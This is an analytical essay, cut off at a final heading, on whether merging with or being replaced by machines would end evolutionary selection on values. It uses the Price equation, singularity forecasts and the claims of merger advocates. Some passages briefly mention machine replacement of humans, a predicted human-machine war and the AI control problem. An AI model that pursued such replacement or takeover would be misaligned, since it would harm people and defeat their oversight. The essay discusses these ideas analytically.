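# Whether human-machine merger would end biological selection pressures on values

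## What selection on values means, and three ways it could end

Natural selection shaped much of what people care about. People want food, sex, company, status and safety for their children partly because ancestors who wanted these things left more descendants. Some writers expect this influence to stop during a technological singularity, a hypothetical period of technological change so fast or deep that machine or enhanced minds far surpass present humans. They think people will then either merge with machines or be replaced by them. Merger covers everything from brain implants to uploading, which is running an emulation of a particular person's brain as software. Replacement means that machines take over without carrying human minds forward. The question is whether either event would stop evolution from shaping the values of future minds. A mind's values are the things it cares about for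 their own sake, together with the dispositions that make it act on them.

Whether merger would stop selection on values depends largely on what "selection" and "stop" mean. Suppose a woman becomes an upload. She never has children, but she likes the idea of there being more of her, so she copies herself once a month, and each copy shares her tastes and does the same. After a year there are 4,096 of her. Her neighbor, also an upload, dislikes copying, and there is still one of him. Nobody was born and no genes were passed on, yet the share of minds that enjoy copying has gone from one half to nearly all. Monthly doubling is slow by the standards of the literature. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) points out that uploads could reproduce almost instantly and that their copies would not need years to grow up, so an upload population might double in days or less.

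### Three conditions, none of them about genes

In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population vary in body and behavior, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population will evolve. Lewontin pointed out that none of the principles requires genes, since the correlation between parent and offspring can come from Mendelian inheritance, the cytoplasm of the cell or culture. The two uploads and their copies meet all three conditions.

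Selection does not require scarcity either. In Lewontin's example, two bacterial strains grow in a broth with more food than they can use, and the strain that divides faster still takes a growing share of the population. He also described experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues let bare RNA molecules copy themselves in a test tube. With a certain inhibitor in the mixture, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary molecule every 4.1 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. The inhibitor is a selection pressure, a feature of the surroundings that makes some inherited variants leave more descendants than others. Removing it ends that pressure, though the molecules still copy themselves and inherit variations.

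Later writers have corrected the wording. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, noted that fitness itself need not be heritable. If tall people leave more children in one generation, and height is heritable, average height rises, even if height makes no difference to anybody's fertility afterwards. He summarizes evolution by natural selection as change due to variation that causes different rates of reproduction and that offspring inherit. Rates matter for uploads. In one of his examples, every individual splits into two, but type A takes one day and type B takes two. Every individual leaves the same number of offspring, but A still takes over because it grows by a factor of 2 a day and B by about 1.41.

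Survival without reproduction is a borderline case. Suppose a fixed stock of uploads never copy themselves, and their hosts switch off those who cannot pay for their computing time. The mix of values shifts toward those that help an upload pay. Godfrey-Smith excludes this kind of pure culling from his definition, but grants that the boundary is unclear. Either way, culling can only select among values that already exist, and each round leaves less to select from.

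### The Price equation

Lewontin's principles give conditions for selection but no amount. For that, evolutionary theorists use an equation due to George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London in the late 1960s. He had more than biology in mind. Price (1995), in *The Nature of Selection*, a manuscript from about 1971 that appeared after his death, called for a single mathematical theory of genetic, chemical, sociological and every other kind of selection. His equation, in the form that Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, sets out, is:

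change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w + E(w × change in z) / mean w

Here z is any trait that can be expressed as a number. For a value, let z be 1 for people who hold it and 0 for those who don't, so that mean z is the share of holders. Fitness, w, is the number of descendants or copies that a person leaves, and mean w is its average over the population. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when holders leave more descendants on average than non-holders, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when they leave the same number. On the right-hand side, "change in z" is the average z of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own z. E is an average over all parents, and because w multiplies the change, parents with more offspring count for more. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls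 the part with the covariance the selection term and the rest the transmission term.

Frank's derivation takes a few lines and assumes nothing about biology. Let q be the share of each type among the parents and q′ the share of the descendants who come from that type, so that q′ = q × w / mean w. Let z′ be the average trait among a type's descendants. The new mean is the sum of q′ × z′, and the old mean is the sum of q × z. Adding and subtracting the sum of q′ × z splits the difference between the means into two terms. The selection term is the sum of (q′ − q) × z, and the transmission term is the sum of q′ × (z′ − z).

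Suppose that in a population of 100, 50 people hold value A and have 3 offspring each, while the other 50 lack it and have 1 each. Mean w is 2. The average of w times z is 1.5, and the product of the averages is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the covariance is 0.5 and the selection term is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. If offspring copy their parents perfectly, the transmission term is zero and A rises from 50% to 75%. Counting the offspring directly gives the same result, since 150 of the 200 hold A.

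Suppose instead that offspring do not resemble their parents, and each has an even chance of holding A. The offspring of holders average 0.5, a change of −0.5, and the offspring of non-holders also average 0.5, a change of +0.5. Weighted by fitness, the average change is half of 3 × (−0.5) plus half of 1 × 0.5, which makes −0.5. Dividing by mean w gives a transmission term of −0.25. This exactly cancels the selection term, so A stays at 50% even though holders out-reproduce non-holders three to one. With resemblance halfway between these extremes, so that three quarters of holders' offspring and one quarter of non-holders' offspring hold A, the share rises to 62.5%.

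The equation is an identity, and critics object that this makes it true but unhelpful. Frank quotes van Veelen and colleagues, who compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win, you must score one more goal than your opponent. Gardner replies that a child learning football does need to know what counts as winning, and that the equation does the same job for selection by defining it. That seems right, but the covariance in one generation does not determine the covariance in the next, so nobody can predict the future of human values from the equation alone.

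It is still a good check on arguments. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky used it against Perry Metzger, who had said that getting rid of Darwinian evolution is "like trying to get rid of gravitation", since selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competing actors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asked how much pressure there would be. Companies compete, die and occasionally spin off new companies, but a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, and if the resemblance has faded after four generations, no more than four generations' worth of selection can ever build up. Self-copying machines might have the opposite problem, because if they are all exact duplicates, there is almost no variation for reproduction to covary with. Yudkowsky argued that selection strong enough to build complex adaptations requires substantial variation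 in traits and in reproduction, a lasting correlation between the two, faithful inheritance over many generations, and frequent births of a large part of the population.

This is a fair reply to Metzger, but it covers less than it may seem to. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay observed that selection can matter a lot without building anything complex. If a single self-copying machine loses the circuit that makes it stop, one step of selection is enough for a disaster. Values can shift in the same way. The uploaded woman's liking for copies was there at the start, and twelve rounds of doubling raised its share of the population from half to more than 99.9% without any new adaptation.

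### Genes, teaching and files

An inheritance channel is the means by which a trait passes on. Three matter here. The genetic channel runs through DNA, the cultural channel through teaching and imitation, and the digital channel through copying files. The channels differ mostly in how the transmission term behaves. Biological selection here means natural selection acting on genes through births and deaths.

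For genes it is usually close to zero. Nettle (2020) gives three reasons in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*: cells copy DNA faithfully whatever its content, the two copies of a gene have equal chances of reaching an egg or sperm, and mutations are random with respect to what would be useful. So when biologists see a lasting trend in a genetic trait, they can usually attribute it to selection.

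We cannot infer selection from a cultural trend alone. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which each new singer learned from five singers of the previous generation, and tracked how complicated the songs were. In the first run, selection favored simple songs, because learners preferred teachers who sang them and copied them accurately. In the second, there was no selection, because learners picked teachers at random, but they remembered the songs as slightly simpler than they were. In the third, selection favored complicated songs, because learners preferred teachers who sang them, but the learners forgot so much that the songs still grew simpler. The average song simplified at almost the same pace in all three runs. Likewise, if a population grows more patient or more peaceable over a century, that change by itself is no evidence of selection.

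Cultural and biological success can also diverge. A person's cultural fitness, in Nettle's sense, is the number of people they influence. Where a prestigious career leaves little time for children, the values of prestigious people may spread through teaching while their genes become rarer. In other cases, cultural and biological success go together. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect, see large families as a divine blessing and oppose birth control, and Bostrom cites a 1953 count of nine children per woman on average. A value that parents teach can therefore spread through births without any gene for it.

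Nettle doubts that culture is a system of inheritance. If two colleagues argue by email until both change their minds, neither is the other's parent or offspring, and because the influence runs in both directions, nobody can say what either one's fitness is. This objection is strong for political and moral opinions, which people revise throughout their lives in conversation with others, but weaker for a first language. Borgstede (2025) partly addresses it in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, with a version of the equation in which being a parent or an offspring is a matter of degree.

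The digital channel could behave like either of the others. A file copy is exact, so copying itself leaves z unchanged and is at least as faithful as genetic inheritance. After that the copy has its own experiences, takes advice and perhaps edits itself, and the transmission term can then be as large as it is in teaching. Yudkowsky's essay mentions a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, to encrypt a machine's replication instructions so that one flipped bit would scramble all of them. A similar safeguard on uploads would keep each line of copies true to its original. It would not remove the differences between one person's line and another's, and selection among uploads would act on those differences.

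Some machine systems do not fit neatly into any of this. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) describes AI systems that persist and change through retraining without reproducing.

### Luck and choice

The covariance in the equation can be positive by accident. If a fire destroys the servers where people without A were living, holders of A leave more copies that year, and the difference appears in the formula as selection. Biologists call such change drift. Gardner defines w as expected fitness, averaged over everything that might have happened, so that the effects of luck average out. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is not quite enough, because an expected value may itself arise by accident. He adds the condition that A evolves by natural selection only if differences in A help cause the differences in reproduction.

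The causal test also distinguishes values that cause copying from values that are only copied along with them. If the uploaded woman loves opera, there are now 4,096 opera lovers, even though her love of opera did not cause the copying. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes, which tends to break up such combinations over the generations. Copying a whole mind keeps all her values together with the one taste that makes her copy herself, so the average mind's values could change a lot even if selection acted on only one disposition.

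In the theory, deliberate choice can be part of natural selection. Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretical importance in the line between natural and artificial selection, and observes that preference and choice are causes in many ordinary cases of "natural" selection, whether or not humans are involved. Selection can also act on variation that somebody designed, since variation doesn't have to be random. Choice can enter the equation in different places. A breeder, or an upload who decides to make a copy, changes w. A parent who picks an embryo's genes, or an upload who adjusts a copy's motives before starting it, changes the transmission term by changing the gap between parent and offspring. If all parents chose the same values for their offspring, their choices would outweigh selection, but if they chose differently and their choices affected how many descendants followed, they would give selection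 new variation to act on.

### What would have to end

"Merger would end selection on values" can mean that genes stop carrying the differences between minds and something else carries them instead. This has already happened in the uploaded woman's case, and the values in her population are changing faster than biological selection could change them.

The end of selection on values can mean that selection of every kind stops. Gardner shows that the covariance of a trait with fitness is the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness on the trait, so for selection to stop, one of the two must be zero. Either everyone has the same values, or differences in values don't affect how many descendants or copies anyone leaves. As the worked example showed, differences in reproduction also have no effect on the next generation's values if offspring inherit nothing from their parents.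 All selection ends only if one of these conditions holds in every channel and continues to hold. Bostrom argues that, if unchecked competition would otherwise lead somewhere terrible, the only remedy is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, which could coordinate control over what determines fitness.

An end to selection on values can also mean that the values past selection produced lose their influence. No term of the Price equation covers this, because the equation starts from a population whose members already have their values and does not depend on where those values came from. Human values can differ greatly from what selection now favors. Bostrom remarks that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Most men don't. They want sex, love and a few children to bring up, because those wants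 helped their ancestors reproduce, and the same wants still guide their lives today.

People who agree about the technology can therefore disagree about whether selection would end, and none of them need be confused. Someone who expects uploading to work will accept that the channel changes, but may deny that selection stops, because some uploads will copy themselves more than others. If a law kept every upload running and banned all copying, selection would stop in every channel, but the uploads would still love, envy and grieve much as their ancestors' genes disposed them to, possibly forever. If they could instead copy themselves freely and rewrite their motives from scratch, the old values might vanish while selection acted on the new ones. The same distinctions apply if machines replace humans, since machines without genes could still carry human values if their makers put them there.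 The distinctions also apply without machines. If every couple in an ordinary human population had exactly two children, and all the children grew up and did the same, genes would still carry differences between minds, but there would be no selection among them.

Each case also requires different evidence. A working brain emulation would be strong evidence that the channel can change. But whether all selection ends depends on who gets to make copies and how many, which the emulation would not settle.

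## Versions of the singularity hypothesis

People who predict a singularity disagree about what would drive it, how fast it would happen and whether humans would take part. Each of these affects how much selection could act on values along the way. The idea is older than the term, which the philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits to a 1983 article by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

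### Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and Hanson

The statistician I. J. Good published the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design even better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. No one built one by then, but the argument does not depend on the date.

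Chalmers distinguishes Good's argument from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. If computers double in speed every two years, and human-level AIs then take over designing them, the AIs will run twice as fast after two years. The next doubling will then take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so in theory speed becomes infinite within four years. Physical limits rule this out, but Chalmers replies that human brains are probably nowhere near those limits, which leaves a lot of room for both speed and intelligence to grow.

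Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, emphasized that people could not see past the event. He wrote that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds much faster than ours would make all existing models of the future useless. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: a computer, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected amplifying human intelligence to be easier than building AI from nothing. But he worried that humans carry "millions of years of evolutionary baggage" that makes them see competition as deadly, and he thought a mind built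 from scratch might be gentler.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolates from trends. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technological change speeds up further change, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. If the rate doubles every decade, the century brings 20 years' worth of progress in its first decade, 40 in its second and 10,240 in its tenth, for a total of 20,460. He expected human-level AI by 2030 and, according to the forum LessWrong, the singularity itself in 2045. In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), published in The Futurist, he described the singularity as a period of change fast enough to alter human life irreversibly, in which people combine their brain power with that of their machines. Kurzweil expects growth to stay finite. As Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he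 preferred an equation whose solution is a double exponential, which grows faster than any ordinary exponential but has a finite value at every date.

In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by foraging, about every 900 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years after industry arrived. Growth therefore sped up roughly 280-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. A third jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months. Hanson thought the most likely cause was machine labor, particularly brain emulations. Workers who can be copied cheaply would be enough for his version, which does not require a machine that redesigns itself.

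Yudkowsky, writing for MIRI (2007), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted such predictions into three schools:

- **Accelerating Change** (Kurzweil): change speeds up because technology feeds on itself. In its strong form, the curve is smooth enough to date future inventions.
- **Event Horizon** (Vinge): smarter-than-human minds will make the future far stranger than people imagine. In its strong form, nobody can predict anything about it.
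- **Intelligence Explosion** (Good, and Yudkowsky himself): smarter minds make still smarter minds. In its strong form, each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction.

The modest forms of the hypothesis support one another, but Yudkowsky observed that the strong forms conflict. Anyone who extends today's curve for computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting events that are unpredictable under the strong Event Horizon claim. They also assume that progress will continue at a human pace after faster minds have taken it over.

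The strong Event Horizon claim seems overstated, because it implies that nobody can say anything about selection after a singularity. A weak chess player cannot predict a champion's next move but can predict who will win. Likewise, if superhuman minds copy themselves at different rates, someone who does not know what they are thinking can still predict that the faster copiers will become more common.

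### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" to mean one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
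3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

He gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation will behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster.

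The second premise depends on whether people first make AI by a method that is easy to extend. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce a genius. Brain emulation has the same problem, because a more accurate emulation only copies the person more closely. Programs and learning algorithms, by contrast, nearly always have room for improvement. Chalmers thinks that people will either reach AI by an extendible method or use emulations to find one.

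The third premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th generation passes 100 times the starting level. If the gains instead halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting level.

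Chalmers gives only brief evidence for proportionality. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and argues that a fairly small difference in ability led Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. He adds that the thesis only has to hold until superintelligence is reached. The argument also doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. It could use programming ability instead, as long as better programmers can create still better ones and the abilities people care about improve along with it. He is less sure which abilities would improve this way, and finds the claim more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

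### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence, but doubts that they will then improve at an exponential or faster rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than us. He argues that this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, since fast growth often stops. For example, in a well-known 1960 model fitted to past growth, world population became infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

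Thorstad argues that Turing is poor evidence for sustained growth because he is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer, so the example does not clearly connect intelligence with design ability. This criticism seems correct, and it leaves the proportionality thesis with little direct support.

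Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, and companies made up the difference by adding people and money. He uses the same figures against Bostrom's 2014 model, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The model assumes that improvement gets easier as machines get smarter. Bostrom inferred this partly from the idea that computers had been doubling in capacity under roughly constant effort, but the effort had been growing.

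The standard reply is that AI would also supply more effort. Ord sets out the model that economists use for this:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is research labor and δ is a constant. Researchers duplicate one another's work, so λ is at most 1, and β is positive because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, A grows more slowly than an exponential, much as Thorstad says. But if AI systems do the research and A measures how efficiently they run, then L is A multiplied by the amount of computing hardware. The exponent on A is then 1 + λ − β, and growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β. If λ = 0.8, doubling A makes progress about 2.5 times as fast when β = 0.5, but only about 1.7 times as fast when β = 1, in which case growth is slower than exponential. Whether diminishing returns prevent faster-than-exponential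 growth therefore depends on the values of λ and β.

Thorstad notes that bottlenecks limit acceleration. If nine tenths of a process can speed up and one tenth cannot, the whole can become at most ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) includes bottlenecks in a model of AI research, but lets tasks partly substitute for one another. Under Tadepalli's estimate of how well they substitute, automating nine tenths of the tasks could raise research output to at most about 370 times its original level, even with unlimited AI labor. This ceiling rises as the human share of tasks shrinks. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, the model would give Thorstad's factor of ten.

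Thorstad's most interesting objection concerns measurement. The number of transistors in the best chips grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains. Ord's paper offers a partial answer for games. Elo ratings, the usual measure of skill in chess, are logarithms of a player's odds of winning, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one. This uncertainty weakens both Thorstad's objection and the proportionality thesis, since Chalmers conceded that his argument would fail on some scales.

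Ord gives a further reason to doubt the most extreme version. He defines the generation time as the time an AI system takes to produce its improved successor. For capability to become infinite by some finite date, generation times must shrink toward zero so fast that their sum is finite. Times of ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on would meet this condition, but times of ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on would not, however large the improvement at each step. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and developing a new chipmaking technology can take decades, so Ord expects generation times to stop shrinking at some minimum. He finds it plausible that growth will speed up as machines replace human researchers, continue as a much faster exponential, and then level off. This would not be a singularity in the mathematical sense, but AI could still far surpass human intelligence if its capability levels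 off high enough.

### The evidence in late 2026

AI capabilities are growing very fast by at least one measure. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Tadepalli reports that the leading models' horizon on a set of software and research tasks has doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, it would become between 35 and 500 times as long in three years. Ord cautions that even an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, and that a system with one could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

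Tadepalli estimated whether such progress could sustain itself with no new hardware or human researchers. In his model, both capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks) have to grow fast enough. He measures each as a return, the number of times the relevant quantity doubles when cumulative research doubles, and both returns have to exceed 1. He estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the 95% interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew values at random from such ranges, an explosion followed in 49% of cases.

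Faster growth in capability alone would change this result less than one might expect, because efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments, which could be another bottleneck. But it covers only software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two slower loops, in which AI also improves chip technology and eventually automates chip production, and either could drive an explosion if software alone were not enough.

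Good's loop already runs partly. Ord lists cases of AI finding better optimization algorithms for training neural networks, designing a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helping write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. AI companies also report that AI speeds up their research. But each company reports different statistics, as Tadepalli notes, and it is unclear whether these are the ones that matter for forecasting an intelligence explosion.

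Thorstad cites two surveys from 2016 that asked when human-level AI would arrive. In one, the median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, and in the other, a 50% chance by 2050. Both surveys are now a decade old, and human-level AI would not necessarily lead to an explosion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of human-level machines.

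### Fusion, replacement or co-evolution

In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce (2020) distinguishes three outcomes: fusion (another name for merger), replacement and co-evolution. In co-evolution, which Pearce favors, biological minds keep changing alongside their machines, largely because people edit their own genes.

Pearce attributes the fusion version to Kurzweil, and the replacement version to Good, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who expects a war that the machines win. The two versions differ mostly in pace. In Kurzweil's, brain scanning and implants advance along with AI, so people have time to merge with machines. In an intelligence explosion, software copies and edits itself within months or even minutes, while human brains stay much as they are.

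But the match is looser than Pearce's labels suggest. Chalmers counts brains with artificial parts as a possible AI+, so an intelligence explosion could begin with enhanced humans. He suspects this would be only a first stage, because a biological core would limit speed. Two of Vinge's routes also start from people. Hanson's faster economy would count as fusion for anyone who became an upload, but it might be closer to replacement for those who stayed biological.

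If Thorstad is right about growth, co-evolution becomes more likely because there is time for it. Pearce similarly says that an imminent intelligence explosion would leave no realistic chance to redesign how humans feel.

### How many human generations

The table counts a human generation as 25 years and starts from 2026.

| Version | Pace | Human generations |
|---|---|---|
| Good and Yudkowsky | Months or less once machines improve themselves | None after it starts |
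| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence by 2030 | None |
| Hanson | Economy doubles in weeks or months after the jump | None after it starts |
| Kurzweil | Singularity in 2045 | Less than one |
| Chalmers | Human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, superintelligence within decades of it | About three, perhaps four or five |
| Steady growth of 2% a year | A thousandfold gain in about 350 years | Fourteen |

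The last row is Thorstad's illustration, not his forecast. The dates for Vinge and Chalmers are for the arrival of capable machines, which would not necessarily dominate at once. Good and Hanson leave the starting date open, so generations could pass before anything happens.

If Kurzweil is right that the singularity will come in 2045, biological selection has less than one full generation left before then, since a child born this year will be 19. If half the population holds a value, and holders have 10% more children than everyone else and pass the value on perfectly, 52% of people will hold it after one generation and 79% after fourteen. If uploads copied themselves every month with the same 10% difference, the value would reach 79% in fourteen months.

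## The view that merging with machines would end biological selection

Most people who want to merge with machines have practical reasons and mention evolution only in passing. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), comes close to saying that merger would end the influence of genes on minds. He describes human history as a transition from animals with biological brains to beings "whose thoughts and identities are no longer shackled to what genetics provides".

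He divides the history of the universe into six epochs. DNA appears in the second, brains in the third and human technology in the fourth. In the fifth, people merge with their technology, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe. By his figures, evolution added about a cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months. That comparison supports a weaker claim than the one about shackles, because genes could keep evolving at their old pace but matter less.

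### Reasons for merging

One reason to merge with machines is to keep pace with AI. Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that does abstract thinking, to computers in the cloud. AI would then extend human minds instead of competing with them. In an October 2025 lecture quoted in MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he said molecule-sized robots would enter the brain through its capillaries to make the connection. He still expects full merger by 2045, with intelligence expanding a millionfold.

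Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, treats the problem as one of bandwidth. In a 2017 speech in Dubai, he said that the speed of the connection between a brain and its digital counterpart matters most, especially for output (quoted in Russian in Kommersant's *Киборги уже существуют*, "Cyborgs already exist"). He suggested that a faster link might keep people useful alongside AI. On December 31, 2025, he announced that Neuralink would begin high-volume production in 2026, with almost fully automated surgery. The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* reported in June 2026 that he expects the technology to give people "superhuman cybernetic abilities" one day. Neuralink started with a much more modest ability. Its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, uses his implant to move a cursor by thought, as Vance describes in *The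 Merge*, a story for LIFE magazine.

In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He concluded that people and machines should become "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise, he guessed, humans might only be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. He has since started a brain-interface company, Merge Labs. It was valued at $850 million in August 2025, according to The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race*, and OpenAI led an investment in it in January 2026, according to *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026).

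Merging might remove a conflict between species, but the merged group would still evolve if some members' values led them to leave more descendants than others.

Kurzweil also wants to escape ageing and death. His *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how* (2024), a book excerpt, argues that evolution left old people poorly defended. If early humans had children young and died in their twenties, mutations that protect against cancer late in life brought no advantage. He predicts that tiny medical robots will take over much of the work of the immune system and organs in the 2030s, and that people will be able to back up their minds by the mid-2040s. He also predicts "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. In 2024 he expected this around 2030 for the most diligent people,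 and in the 2025 lecture he put it at roughly 2032. Jefferson Public Radio (2025) quotes him as saying he does not guarantee immortality.

Merger might also keep human values dominant. Musk said in Dubai that a fast link might solve the control problem, which is how to make powerful AI do what people want. *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly argues that people will struggle to keep a collective grasp on the world unless they fuse with machines faster. The hope seems to be that an AI that is part of a person will have no separate goals to impose.

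This is the least convincing of the reasons. Kurzweil expects the digital part of a merged mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part and eventually to dominate. Whose values govern the merged mind then depends on how someone built the digital part, and attaching it to a brain does not settle that. In *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, Kurzweil told BBC Science Focus that the singularity is the point "where we no longer have control of AI".

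Others want to be free of evolved limits, including some of their own wants. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a critical essay in The New Atlantis, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who resents his "very insistent drives" because they take enormous effort to satisfy and never go away. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping human values in charge. Hunger, lust and the wish for status are human values too, so someone who merges to get rid of them is giving up some human values. People could keep some drives and drop others, but then their choices would decide which values survive, and merger would only give them the means.

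### From merger to the end of genetic selection

Put together, the advocates' claims support an argument in five steps:

1. Merged minds persist without births, because people stop ageing and keep backups.
2. New minds come from copying or design instead of conception. Altman wrote that humans would be the first species ever to design its own descendants.
3. Minds edit their own traits within a lifetime.
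4. So genes no longer account for the differences between minds.
5. So biological selection no longer changes values.

Step 5 follows from step 4. A genetic variant that makes no difference to anyone's values may still spread, for example because it protects against malaria, but its spread will not change what people care about. The problem is in the reasoning that leads to step 4.

Long lives do not prevent births. In the earlier example of 100 people, half held a value whose holders had three children each, while everyone else had one, so 75% of the children held it. If the parents live forever, they count too, and holders make up 200 of 300 people, or 67%. Immortality slows the change, but only an end to births would stop it. Immortality could even extend selection to new traits. Kurzweil himself says that selection did little about the diseases of old age because people had their children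 young. If people could have children at 90, dispositions that appear only late in life would start to affect how many descendants they leave.

Editing ends selection on genes only if it removes the differences that genes make. Suppose that in the original example, with mortal parents, a genetic variant decides who has three children and who has one. Everyone then edits their wish for children at random, so that half of each group has one more child than before and the other half has one fewer. The heritability of family size, which is the share of its differences that goes with genetic differences, falls from 100% to 50%. But carriers still have three children on average and non-carriers one, so the variant's share of the population still rises from 50% to 75%. It would stay at 50% if everyone edited themselves to want the same number, such as two. Edits that only add new differences can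 therefore lower heritability without slowing selection on genes.

### An implant in someone who still has children

A brain implant does not alter eggs or sperm, so a Neuralink recipient's children will inherit the recipient's genes but not the implant. If they get implants later, it will be because someone taught them about implants, persuaded them to get one or paid for it, which is cultural inheritance. Steps 1 and 2 therefore fail, because births continue and new minds still come from conception.

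Step 3 could be partly true, since a future implant might alter moods and motives. But the implants Kurzweil describes would mainly improve abstract thinking. A person could become a million times better at working out how to get what they want without wanting anything different. Genetic differences in sociability or in the wish for children could survive that kind of merger and keep affecting how many children people have.

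Implants could still change which values selection favors. A device that restores speech or movement to people who would otherwise have struggled to start a family removes a disadvantage. The New Atlantis recounts Kurzweil's prediction that people would prefer virtual sex to ordinary sex by 2019. The date was wrong, but if it ever happens, a strong sex drive will lead to children less reliably, and selection will favor people who want children for their own sake.

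Altman counts much looser ties as merger. He thought the merger had already begun by 2017, because phones directed what people did and search engines determined what they thought. He also suggested that a close friendship with a chatbot could be one form of it. In that sense, people have been merging with machines for about a decade while still having children in the ordinary way.

### Replacing the brain piece by piece

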